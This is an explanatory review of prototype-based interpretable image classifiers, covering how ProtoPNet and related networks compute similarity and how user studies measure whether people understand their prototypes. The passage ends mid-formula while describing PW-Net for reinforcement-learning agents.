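# Human involvement in prototype-based interpretable models: does it make them more understandable?

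## What is a prototype network, and where can people take part in it?

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies an input by measuring how closely it resembles a small set of stored examples. These examples, or the internal vectors tied to them, are called prototypes, and they also serve as the explanation for the network's prediction. For example, a bird classifier of this kind might output "red-bellied woodpecker" and show a photograph of a woodpecker's head beside the region of the new picture that matched it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun et al., 2025) includes these models among the networks that produce their explanation in the same computation as the prediction, whereas post-hoc methods attach a separate explainer to a finished network. Most of the research is on images. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski et al., 2025)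 surveyed 53 papers on networks that compare parts of an input with prototypes, and 42 of them deal with images.

Training normally selects the prototypes, and people can find the results confusing. Researchers have therefore involved people at various stages to choose examples, remove bad ones, or teach the network what looks similar to humans. Whether this makes the models easier to understand depends partly on how a prototype network computes its output, which determines what a person can change, and partly on what counts as understanding.

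### Comparison with stored cases

The oldest version of the idea, the nearest-neighbour classifier, needs no neural network. It keeps every training case, finds the few closest to a new case and copies their label. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) link such methods to case-based reasoning, in which people handle a new situation by recalling similar ones. They note that case-based reasoning is popular in fields such as medicine, where a system has to justify its outcomes.

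Finding the closest match requires a space in which to measure distance. Distances between raw pixels mostly reflect the data rather than the model, and shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes many pixels even though the bird is the same. Most recent methods therefore measure distance in latent space, the space of internal vectors that a trained network computes on the way to its output, where distance reflects what the network treats as similar. But people viewing the images can't see that space. Poché and colleagues give the example of two red, round objects, which a person may think are matched by colour when the model is responding to their shape.

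A prototype network classifies an input by comparing it with a small set of prototypes instead of with every known case. It learns the prototypes and a latent space together, so that a few comparisons are enough to predict the class.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a picture

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) set the pattern for prototype networks with ProtoPNet, which they trained in *This Looks Like That* to tell apart 200 species of bird. ProtoPNet starts with a backbone, the image-processing layers of a standard classifier. The backbone turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a patch vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that represents one region of the picture.

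A prototype in ProtoPNet is a vector of the same length, so it can stand for a piece of a bird, such as a head or a wing bar. Such a prototype is a prototypical part. Every species gets ten, which makes 2,000 in all. For each prototype the network computes the squared distance d² to all 49 patch vectors and converts each distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when a patch matches a prototype exactly. With ε = 0.0001 and the natural logarithm, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.40, and a squared distance of 2 scores 0.41. The score approaches zero for distant patches but never falls below it. Because the score drops steeply near the prototype, one patch at a squared distance of 0.1 scores about as much as six patches at a squared distance of 2 combined.

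The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, a step called max pooling. This gives each prototype one score, which measures how strongly that part appears anywhere in the picture. The score does not depend on where the part appears or how often.

The last layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the products for each class. Chen and colleagues begin training with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. As an example, consider a toy network with these weights, two species, and two prototypes for each species.

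| Prototype | Smallest d² | Similarity | Weight for woodpecker | Weight for sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker A | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Woodpecker B | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sparrow A | 2 | 0.41 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Sparrow B | 1 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 1 |

The woodpecker score is 2.40 + 1.10 − 0.5 × (0.41 + 0.69) = 2.95. The sparrow score is 0.41 + 0.69 − 0.5 × (2.40 + 1.10) = −0.65. A softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities, gives the woodpecker about 97%. Matches in the real network can be much closer. In Chen and colleagues' example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against its prototype and the wing scores 4.392. If ε is 0.0001, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012.

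### Training and projection

Training runs in three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the last-layer weights stay fixed at 1 and −0.5. The loss combines a penalty for wrong classifications with two other terms, a cluster cost and a separation cost. The cluster cost is low when every training image has at least one patch near a prototype of its own class, and the separation cost is low when patches are far from the prototypes of other classes.

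At this point a prototype is still a vector that corresponds to no picture. Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same class. To display the result, Chen and colleagues run the source image through the network, enlarge the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the image, and show the viewer the part of the image inside the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values.

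The last stage trains only the final weights. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning by elimination (it is a sparrow because it lacks a woodpecker's head). If those weights reach zero in the toy network and the others stay at 1, the scores become 3.50 and 1.10, and the woodpecker's probability is about 92%.

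Projection could in principle make the classifier much less accurate, since it moves every prototype after the network has learned to rely on its position. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. If the moves are small and several other assumptions hold, the correct class's score falls by at most m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) and a wrong class's score rises by at most the same amount, where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm is always at least 2, so with ten prototypes per class, the proof guarantees an unchanged prediction only for pictures whose top two scores differ by about 14 points or more. This guarantee is rather loose, but the measured accuracy is more reassuring. On cropped bird pictures, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the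 same backbone without prototypes, and it was higher with two of the six backbones.

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues used each output channel of the backbone as a prototype, replacing the separate prototype vectors. Training pushes every patch to belong to just one channel. All classes share the prototypes through nonnegative weights, most of which are zero. A viewer sees each prototype as the ten patches that activate it most. These patches also make it possible to check the prototype's purity, which is the share of them that show the same object part.

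A third design is ProtoPool, which *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes as having explicit prototype vectors, like ProtoPNet, that several classes can share, as in PIP-Net. Sharing matters when people edit the network, because deleting a shared prototype changes the score of every class that uses it, while deleting one from a finished ProtoPNet mostly affects a single class.

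### Where a person can enter

ProtoPNet's loss does not require prototypes to make sense to people. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which one class consists of pictures that contain either a sun or a dog. A network that only has to give pictures of the same class the same prototypes can satisfy its loss and classify well with a single prototype that responds to both suns and dogs, though this would explain very little.

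Even networks like these involve human judgment. Chen and colleagues decided on ten prototypes per class and cropped the images to the birds, and Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on pairs of altered images that a person would still call similar. But no one chose the prototypes. A prototype is machine-chosen if training or a selection algorithm picked it without a human choice, and hand-picked if a person selected it.

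The earliest way people can take part is by choosing the prototypes. Someone picks an image, or part of one, the backbone converts it into a vector, and that vector serves as the prototype from then on. PW-Net, a wrapper around trained reinforcement-learning agents, works this way. Projection is unnecessary because the vector already belongs to a real example. But while projection moves a prototype only to the *nearest* real patch, the example a person finds typical may be far from where training would have placed the prototype. The proof about small moves then doesn't apply, and the rest of the network has to adapt to the choice.

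People can also edit a network that already has prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues list the possible edits as adding relevant prototypes, removing redundant ones and adjusting the weights. Each is easy to follow in the toy network, where changing a weight rescales one term in a sum and deleting a prototype removes its term. This transparency is one of the better arguments for the architecture, since an ordinary classifier has no single term that a person could remove in this way.

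Rejection is a kind of edit aimed at confounds, which are features that accompany a class in the training data without being part of what defines it, such as a background or a watermark. Suppose the patch behind the prototype Woodpecker A shows tree bark. With the foreign weights at zero, deleting that prototype lowers the woodpecker's score from 3.50 to 1.10, level with the sparrow's. The network therefore favored the woodpecker, at 92% probability, only because of the bark.

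Chen and colleagues automatically prune any prototype whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, because such patches usually show background. This should remove sky and leaves, which appear behind every species. It would miss the bark if only woodpeckers in the training set sit on trunks, since all the nearest patches would then come from the right class. A person looking at the patch can see that it shows bark and reject it. However, deletion may not last, because further training can produce the same prototype again. ProtoPDebug, an interactive system that Elhadri and colleagues describe, therefore adds a loss term that discourages the network from relearning what a user has rejected.

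The least direct way to take part is to supply judgments and leave the prototypes to training. People can rate how good a prototype looks, sort examples into groups, or say which of two pictures is more like a third. Elhadri and colleagues cite one method that trains a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings, and then uses it to reweight, reselect and retrain the prototypes. This suits a model with 2,000 prototypes, which hardly anyone will inspect one by one. Similarity judgments can also reshape the latent space and so change every d² in the table, while a deletion leaves all the distances as they were. The drawback is that the person can no longer see what the intervention did.

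### What "more understandable" can mean

The simplest way to find out whether people understand an explanation is to ask them how good it is. Researchers collect ratings of clarity, trust or preference, or ask whether the explanation supports the prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) uses a version called the agreement task, in which participants see one prediction with its explanation and say how confident they are that the prediction is correct. This measures how strongly participants believe the prediction, and Kim and colleagues treat it as a gauge of confirmation bias more than of understanding.

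A stricter test is whether people can predict the model's output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines this task as forward simulation. People receive an input and an explanation, then predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is right. Some researchers also ask people to predict the model's failures. In the counterfactual simulation used in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the input.

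Forward simulation is easy to set up badly with prototype networks, because the explanation can reveal the model's output. Anyone who sees the table above can add up the similarities and answer "woodpecker" without knowing what any of the prototypes depicts. Prior knowledge can also inflate scores, since a bird expert who ignores the explanations and names the species will agree with an 80%-accurate model on about 80% of the pictures. Hase and Bansal prevented both problems. They tested people on inputs other than the explained ones, and they balanced the test set between the model's correct and incorrect outputs so that knowing the true label did not help. They also measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants similarly study explained examples and then predict the model's output for new images without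 explanations.

The baseline matters as much as the task. In *Proto-lm* (2023), which tests a prototype network for text, annotators in the baseline condition see randomly chosen prototypes instead of the ones most similar to the input. This comparison shows how much the right examples help beyond having any examples at all. A study of hand-picked prototypes similarly needs to compare them with machine-chosen ones. Because studies with people are hard to scale, some researchers now have a language model make the predictions instead of human participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can do this without using the explanation at all.

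Spotting a model's errors is a different skill from predicting its output. Kim and colleagues measure it with a distinction task, in which participants see four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and choose the correct one. They hide the class names so that participants must rely on the explanations, and guessing gives 25% accuracy. In the same study, participants rate how similar each prototype is to the region it matched. Their ratings differed from the model's similarity scores.

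Finally, researchers can measure performance at a joint task by scoring the decisions a person makes with the model's advice and explanation at hand. This is closest to what a hospital or a bank would care about, but it is also the most expensive kind of study. Elhadri and colleagues report that the field rarely tests explanations with domain experts on real tasks.

### Why a gain on one measure need not carry over

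Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates, using film reviews and census records. One was a prototype model, simpler than ProtoPNet, that assigns an input to the class of its nearest prototype. Its explanations raised participants' accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on the counterfactual test, with a margin of error of 8.6. On the forward test accuracy changed by −2.6 points, which is easily explained by chance. The counterfactual result calls for some caution because it was the only one of ten combinations of method and test to pass the 5% threshold, and ten independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time. Participants' ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them on the counterfactual test, which is the more important finding for prototypes because their appeal is so immediate.

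*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that the explanations people preferred depended on their task. Participants saw pictures of meals and the output of a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI's judgment was explained either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Participants who had to predict the AI's judgment preferred and trusted the similar meals. Others, who had to make the judgment themselves with the AI's advice, preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, yet caught the AI's errors better with the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to attention, because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision spend as little effort on it as possible.

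That experiment used a mock-up AI and no prototype network, so the direction of the result may not transfer to prototype networks, but the explanation for it probably does. People can tell at a glance whether they like a prototype. To predict the model, they need some idea of which features drive the similarity, and to catch an error, they have to notice that a match is bad even though the network scored it highly. Replacing blurry patches with clear ones could easily make people like the prototypes more without helping them predict the model or catch its errors.

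### Plausibility and faithfulness

The choice of measure rests on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility more precisely, calling an explanation plausible if it persuades people of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right or the explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are highly plausible but not very faithful. Their example is a judge who reads a model's estimate that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the attached explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

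Good results on a joint task do not rule this out. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. They conclude that human judgment cannot measure faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

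Supporters of prototype networks reply that the networks' explanations are faithful by design. This is true of the step from similarities to a decision. The similarities enter the sum, so a table like the one above records exactly how the toy network reached its decision. The step from pictures to similarities is less clear. A viewer sees a rectangle cut from a training image, but the network compares vectors, and the rectangle does not show whether colour, shape or texture brought two vectors close together. Elhadri and colleagues also describe a benchmark that changes the background of a picture and exposes cases in which the explanation highlights one region while the model relies on another. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating inherent interpretability as a claim that needs testing, and grading faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. For prototypes, one such test alters a single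 property of the input, such as colour, and checks whether the prototype still responds.

Which of the two properties people affect depends on where they take part. Someone who swaps a murky patch for a clear photograph makes the explanation more plausible, but the network still compares vectors in the same latent space, and the photograph may describe those comparisons no better than the patch did. Deleting the bark prototype removes a term from the computation, so it changes the model as well as the explanation. Training on human similarity judgments could bring the network's comparisons closer to the ones a viewer assumes it is making.

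## How well do people understand prototypes chosen by the machine?

Human involvement is worthwhile only if it improves on the prototypes that training selects by itself. Since the early 2020s, researchers have studied how well people understand those prototypes, and the results depend heavily on the task. In the better designs, people find nearly every machine-chosen prototype clear. They have much more trouble seeing why the network matched a prototype to a particular region, and they are poor at telling from the explanation whether a prediction is right.

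### When similar vectors do not look similar

The early criticism of ProtoPNet concerned how it measures similarity. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that its explanations work only if patches that are close in latent space also look similar to a person, and vice versa. Otherwise the viewer would have to read the latent vectors to make sense of a score.

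The researchers tested whether parts of images with close vectors always look alike, using a technique from research on fooling classifiers. They started with a correctly classified picture and a prototype that matched a sensible part of it, such as the bird's head. An optimiser searched for a small change to the pixels that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. The network still classified the species correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a higher score than the real head had originally received.

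Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified pictures. They could move at least one of the five in 99.5% of the pictures with one backbone and in 93% with another.

The other experiment is more worrying because it needed no attacker to add noise to the pictures. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, heavily compressed their pictures as JPEGs, and trained new networks on the mixture. A dataset assembled from several sources could easily contain such a difference in compression. They then gave the networks the uncompressed test pictures. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but the similarity scores in their examples dropped sharply, and different prototypes scored highest.

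Accuracy fell too, from 80% to 45% with one of the three backbones. Only the pictures of the compressed species differed between the two test sets, and they make up about half of each set, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 71 percentage points. The networks had come to rely heavily on the compression, a confound that people couldn't see in the prototypes. A compressed picture of a wing still looks like a wing, so it gives people no visible reason to reject the prototype, unlike a picture of tree bark.

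Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately disturbed pictures cut the attack's success rate to 34% and 27%, but it also reduced accuracy on normal pictures by about 20 points. Compressing half of the training pictures at random, regardless of species, reduced accuracy much less. Networks trained this way reached 75–78% accuracy on both compressed and uncompressed pictures, and their scores varied less between the two versions, though some erratic changes remained.

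Hoffmann and colleagues ran no study with participants. They judged similarity themselves, which is enough to establish that a head and a stomach look different, but doesn't show how often people disagree with the network on normal pictures. They presented the work as a call for caution and did not dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

### Can people name the class from its prototypes?

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues asked 15 people to judge prototypes from two networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each branching point, it checks whether one prototype is present in the picture and chooses a branch accordingly, until it reaches a class. It needs only about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, but most of them do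 not belong to any particular class.

Participants saw prototypes for ten everyday classes, so they needed no knowledge of birds. In a game of "Guess who?", they tried to name the class from its prototypes, and were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. Then, knowing the class, they judged whether each prototype was useful for identifying it. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful.

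The 98% score is compatible with the 27% because ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, and one or two revealing ones are enough to win the game. Some of its prototypes for "snowmobile" show the entire snowmobile. Recognising a snowmobile in such a picture is easy and requires no understanding of the network. The usefulness ratings are therefore more informative, although the study was small, with 15 people and ten classes.

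Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also examined why so many prototypes add little. Of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a black-and-white water bird, five show the neck. Other classes have several prototypes of background. To rule out cluttered photographs as the cause, they generated simple scenes in which every class had two solid shapes that appeared in no other class. ProtoPNet learned two similar prototypes for each class rather than one for each shape, because recognising one shape is enough to identify the class and the loss does not reward learning the other. In a slightly harder version, where classes shared some shapes, all the prototypes of one class showed background, but test accuracy was still high.

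The redundancy therefore comes from the training objective, and cleaner data would not remove it. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues suggested using human feedback during training to identify the useful prototypes.

### Can people tell a right prediction from a wrong one?

A person who uses a classifier mostly needs to know when to distrust it. Kim and colleagues tested this in HIVE with 950 participants, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided into 19 studies of 50. Most had heard of machine learning or knew the basics. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that explain a prediction with a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image regions that most influenced the prediction. GradCAM produces heatmaps for an ordinary classifier, while BagNet is a network designed for the purpose.

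In the agreement task, where participants judge a single prediction from its explanation, they accepted 73% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 54% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree the figures were 66% and 63%, so its explanations barely helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The same problem appeared with GradCAM's heatmaps, which don't use prototypes. People shown these accepted 72% of correct bird predictions and 67% of wrong ones. All three kinds of explanation made people inclined to believe the prediction.

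In the distinction task, participants had to pick the correct prediction out of four, so guessing would give 25%. On pictures that the model had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. They did better than either with GradCAM, at 71.2%, and reached 45.6% with BagNet. When Kim and colleagues repeated the task with pictures that the model had misclassified, accuracy fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. They did not run this version with the two prototype networks. The 54.5% probably overstates how much ProtoPNet helps people, because it excludes the pictures the model gets wrong, which are the ones where a person's help would matter.

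Participants had little trouble with ProtoTree's decision tree itself, answering 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly. They seemed to struggle with the comparisons at each branching point. When they rated how similar each prototype was to the region it matched, their ratings had almost no relation to ProtoTree's similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

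ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable across pictures, so Kim and colleagues compared rankings and found correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither is statistically significant. The reported p-values correspond to only about ten data points each, too few to rule out a modest positive correlation. The evidence for a gap between human and model similarity is therefore weaker for ProtoPNet than the negative correlations make it appear, though strong agreement between the two would be hard to reconcile with these results.

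Participants nevertheless valued explanations. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. On average, they wanted an extra 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 for a medium-risk use such as a grocery checkout, and 10.9 for a high-risk use such as autonomous driving. Even the lowest of these exceeds ProtoPNet's largest accuracy loss on cropped bird pictures, 3.5 points. But the question was hypothetical, and participants had just struggled to use the explanations. They rated their own understanding lower after learning how they had done.

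### Clear prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to several features of HIVE. It covered two prototype networks and one dataset of birds. It used fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each step of the scale means. Its participants had no known expertise in telling 200 species apart. It displayed prototypes as rectangles, which can include much of the bird when the network is responding to the branch behind it. It also hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, although the network combines the scores of all the prototypes.

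The objection about ratings applies to the similarity judgments but not to the distinction task, where people only had to pick one of four options. The objection about hidden scores is reasonable because participants who don't see them lack information the network uses, but showing the scores can give the answer away.

The more useful contribution of Davoodi and colleagues was to test three questions separately: whether the prototype itself is clear, whether it resembles the region it matched, and whether a person can predict the model's output from the explanation. They trained six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. The networks were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool and three variants of ProtoPNet. Of these variants, TesNet pushes the prototypes within a class to differ as much as possible, SPARROW adds penalties meant to make each prototype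 unique and narrow, and Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position. Mechanical Turk workers had to pass a qualification test, and the tasks on clarity and resemblance contained hidden check questions. The workers saw an outline around the area of strongest activation instead of a rectangle.

In the clarity task, workers saw two prototypes from different networks and chose the one whose outlined patch contained identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. They could also answer "both" or "none". The resemblance task had the same layout, but each option paired a prototype with the region it had matched. In the prediction task, workers guessed which class the model had chosen for a picture. They saw the ten most active prototypes for that picture, each with its matched region, a relative confidence and a numbered class.

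| Network | Prototype is clear | Prototype resembles its match | People predict the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

As the middle column shows, workers accepted no more than half of any network's matches as similar. TesNet, whose prototypes were almost all clear, did only slightly better than ProtoPNet. The task's layout can't explain much of this shortfall. Workers comparing two acceptable options may forget that they can choose both, but the clarity task had the same layout and produced a score of 95%.

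ProtoTree's 89.6% also seems inconsistent with Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' finding that 20% of its prototypes were fully useful, but the two results come from different datasets and different questions. A patch can clearly show a bird's head and still not help people name the species, particularly if the network uses it to sort many species into two groups. Someone who reports that people "understand" a prototype could mean that they can tell what it shows or that it helps them name the species.

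The last column should be read more sceptically. Because the class numbers were shown next to the prototypes, a worker could find the model's answer by looking for the number that appeared most often with the highest confidence. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only the pictures for which the top ten prototypes alone gave the same output as the full set. A score of 96% shows that people can follow the final sum, but not that they saw any likeness between the prototypes and the picture. Judging by the middle column, they often would not have seen one.

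ProtoPool failed even this easy test. Each of its shared prototypes came with three class numbers instead of one. On the bird dataset, only 12% of its outputs stayed the same when Davoodi and colleagues kept just the ten most active prototypes, and only 39% when they kept 100 of its 202. ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet could reproduce most of their outputs with ten. Using a smaller set of shared prototypes made individual decisions harder to follow here, even though it left people with less to look at.

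While preparing the study, Davoodi and colleagues found a likely reason for the poor matches. On the cats and dogs, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with just seven prototypes, one for each class, yet those prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. A classifier can be right without a close match, because it only has to place a picture closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones. Suppose a network has one woodpecker prototype and one sparrow prototype, and the best patches in a new picture of a woodpecker lie at squared distances of 2 and 3 from them. ProtoPNet's formula gives similarities of 0.41 and 0.29, so the network correctly chooses the woodpecker, although neither patch matches its prototype well. The viewer sees a correct answer, but the explanation for it is a woodpecker's head next to a vaguely related patch.

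### What newer models have changed

Two studies from 2026 suggest that better training can improve machine-chosen prototypes considerably, with no one selecting or editing them.

*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for learning prototypes from electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings doctors use to diagnose heart conditions. Most prototype networks learn prototypes from labelled examples. ProtoSSL first learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled tracings, by training the network to activate them in similar patterns for different tracings from the same patient. An algorithm then assigns 14 prototypes to each diagnosis, based on how well their activations separate tracings with the diagnosis from tracings without it. Finally, the method projects the prototypes onto segments of real tracings.

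Seven final-year medical students compared ProtoSSL's prototypes with those of a network trained directly on the diagnoses, without knowing which network had produced which. The study used 20 tracings and four diagnoses: heart attack, two kinds of blocked conduction, and premature beats. The students rated 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, against 66.4% for the other network. They also found 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches between a prototype and the patient's tracing convincing, against 67.9% for the other network.

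Song and colleagues had very few participants, but all seven favoured the same side in each comparison. The p-value of 0.0156 reported for both comparisons is the lowest their test can give with seven people, and it can occur only if they are unanimous.

The network with the less popular prototypes was the better classifier, with an AUROC of 0.900 against 0.881 for the version of ProtoSSL that the students saw. (AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case with a diagnosis than to a random case without it, here averaged over the diagnoses in the dataset.) Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that separate the diagnoses, whether or not a doctor would call them typical, while training on unlabelled data favours patterns that recur. That fits the results for TesNet with seven prototypes. The trade-off may be avoidable, however, because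 ProtoSSL reached 0.911 after further training on labels, which was higher than the other network's score. The students did not rate that version's prototypes, so it isn't known whether they stayed as clear.

The 82.9% also doesn't show that the similarity problem has gone away, even though it is well above the 30–40% range in the table above. The ECG study included only tracings that both networks had diagnosed correctly, and its participants had clinical training and judged whether a match was convincing for a known diagnosis. A prototype that is a textbook case of the right diagnosis could pass that test quite easily. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured how acceptable the explanations were, not whether they help in practice.

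In October, *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem of prototypes that match different parts in different pictures. It builds on a large image model already trained on unlabelled pictures, and leaves that model unchanged. It learns 1,024 prototypes, allows at most 16 in any one picture, and assigns every location to exactly one, so prototypes cannot overlap or spread freely over the scene. A separate code records how the part looks in each picture, such as the type of wheel, so the prototype only has to represent "wheel".

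Pardyl and colleagues asked 120 people to evaluate prototypes from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, a method that attaches words to visual concepts. The pictures came from datasets of birds, cars and a broader range of objects. Participants rated how consistently a prototype captured the same part on a scale of 1 to 5, and they rated DisParQ significantly higher than the other two. They then chose which of four marked regions in a new picture matched the prototype. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

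The matching task is the more valuable of the two because it has a right answer, so participants can't do well merely by liking the pictures. It is also closer to the middle column of the table than anything in the ECG study. Assuming participants either recognised the right region or guessed at random, they recognised it about 59% of the time with DisParQ and 47% with PIP-Net.

An automatic test supports the same conclusion, though its results varied greatly with the subject of the pictures. Pardyl and colleagues described each labelled part of a picture by the prototypes it contained, then searched all other pictures for the region with the most similar description. On the broad set of objects, that region showed the same part 79.7% of the time. On birds, where a part was a single marked point such as the beak, it did so 36.8% of the time, which was still the best result among the label-free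 methods they compared.

DisParQ's gain in clarity came with little loss of accuracy, unlike ProtoSSL's. A simple classifier on top of DisParQ identified 89.4% of the birds correctly, against 90.4% for the same image model without any prototypes. However, it is harder to trace how DisParQ's prototypes lead to its output. ProtoPNet adds up similarities, but DisParQ passes its parts through another neural network before classification. People therefore can't add up the parts' contributions, and to find out how much a part mattered, they have to remove it and run that network again.

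### Where human involvement could still help

Clarity has little room to improve. TesNet's prototypes already score 95.2% and ProtoSSL's 91.4%, which leaves fewer than 5 and 9 points to gain. A study could still report a large improvement by choosing a weak baseline, so any claim that hand-picked prototypes are clearer depends on which machine-chosen ones they are compared with. If people picked prototypes by hand and 95% of them were clear, that would be 30 points better than ProtoPNet but no better than TesNet, which achieved its score by changing the loss function.

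The resemblance between a prototype and its match has much more room for improvement than clarity does. TesNet scored 30 points higher than ProtoPNet on clarity but less than 3 points higher on resemblance, and the other four networks scored lower than ProtoPNet on resemblance. DisParQ's result is encouraging, but its participants still missed the right region in almost a third of cases. Recognising that a prototype stands for a wheel is also easier than knowing which property of the wheel produced the match. Human judgment is hardest to replace in measuring resemblance, because the network's own distances are in question.

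The largest gap may be in catching errors, where people accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. Neither 2026 study looked at this. Song and colleagues excluded wrong predictions, and Pardyl and colleagues asked about parts, not predictions. Clearer prototypes might make a bad match easier to spot or make a wrong answer more convincing.

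## Are hand-picked prototypes easier to understand?

The closest thing to a direct test of hand-picked prototypes comes from research on agents that play simple video games. One group of researchers chose the prototypes by hand, and two later groups tried to remove the need for human choice. In the most recent study, participants rated hand-picked prototypes slightly higher than machine-chosen ones for most actions. But when participants had to predict whether the agent would fail, they saw either machine-chosen prototypes or no explanation, so it is still unclear whether hand-picking helps people make such predictions.

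### How PW-Net works

An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries out actions and gradually learns which ones earn rewards. In Car Racing, a basic driving simulation, the agent steers, accelerates and brakes, and earns rewards for getting round the track quickly without leaving the road. The finished agent is an ordinary neural network, so it provides no explanation of why the car brakes.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) adds prototypes to a trained agent. Its Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) keeps the agent's encoder, which turns the current game state into a vector z. It replaces the final layer, which turned z into an action, with a comparison between z and a few prototypes. Each prototype is a whole game state, such as a picture of a car entering a bend, rather than part of one.

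In PW-Net, people choose the prototypes. The code's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, lists four driving concepts: right turn, left turn, accelerate and brake. People also set the weights that connect each prototype to an action, whereas in ProtoPNet they are set by training.

Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the calculation. Each prototype p has its own small projection network h, which converts z into a vector to compare with that prototype. PW-Net measures similarity with ProtoPNet's formula and adds up the results for each action:

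action = Σ weight × similarity(h(z), p)

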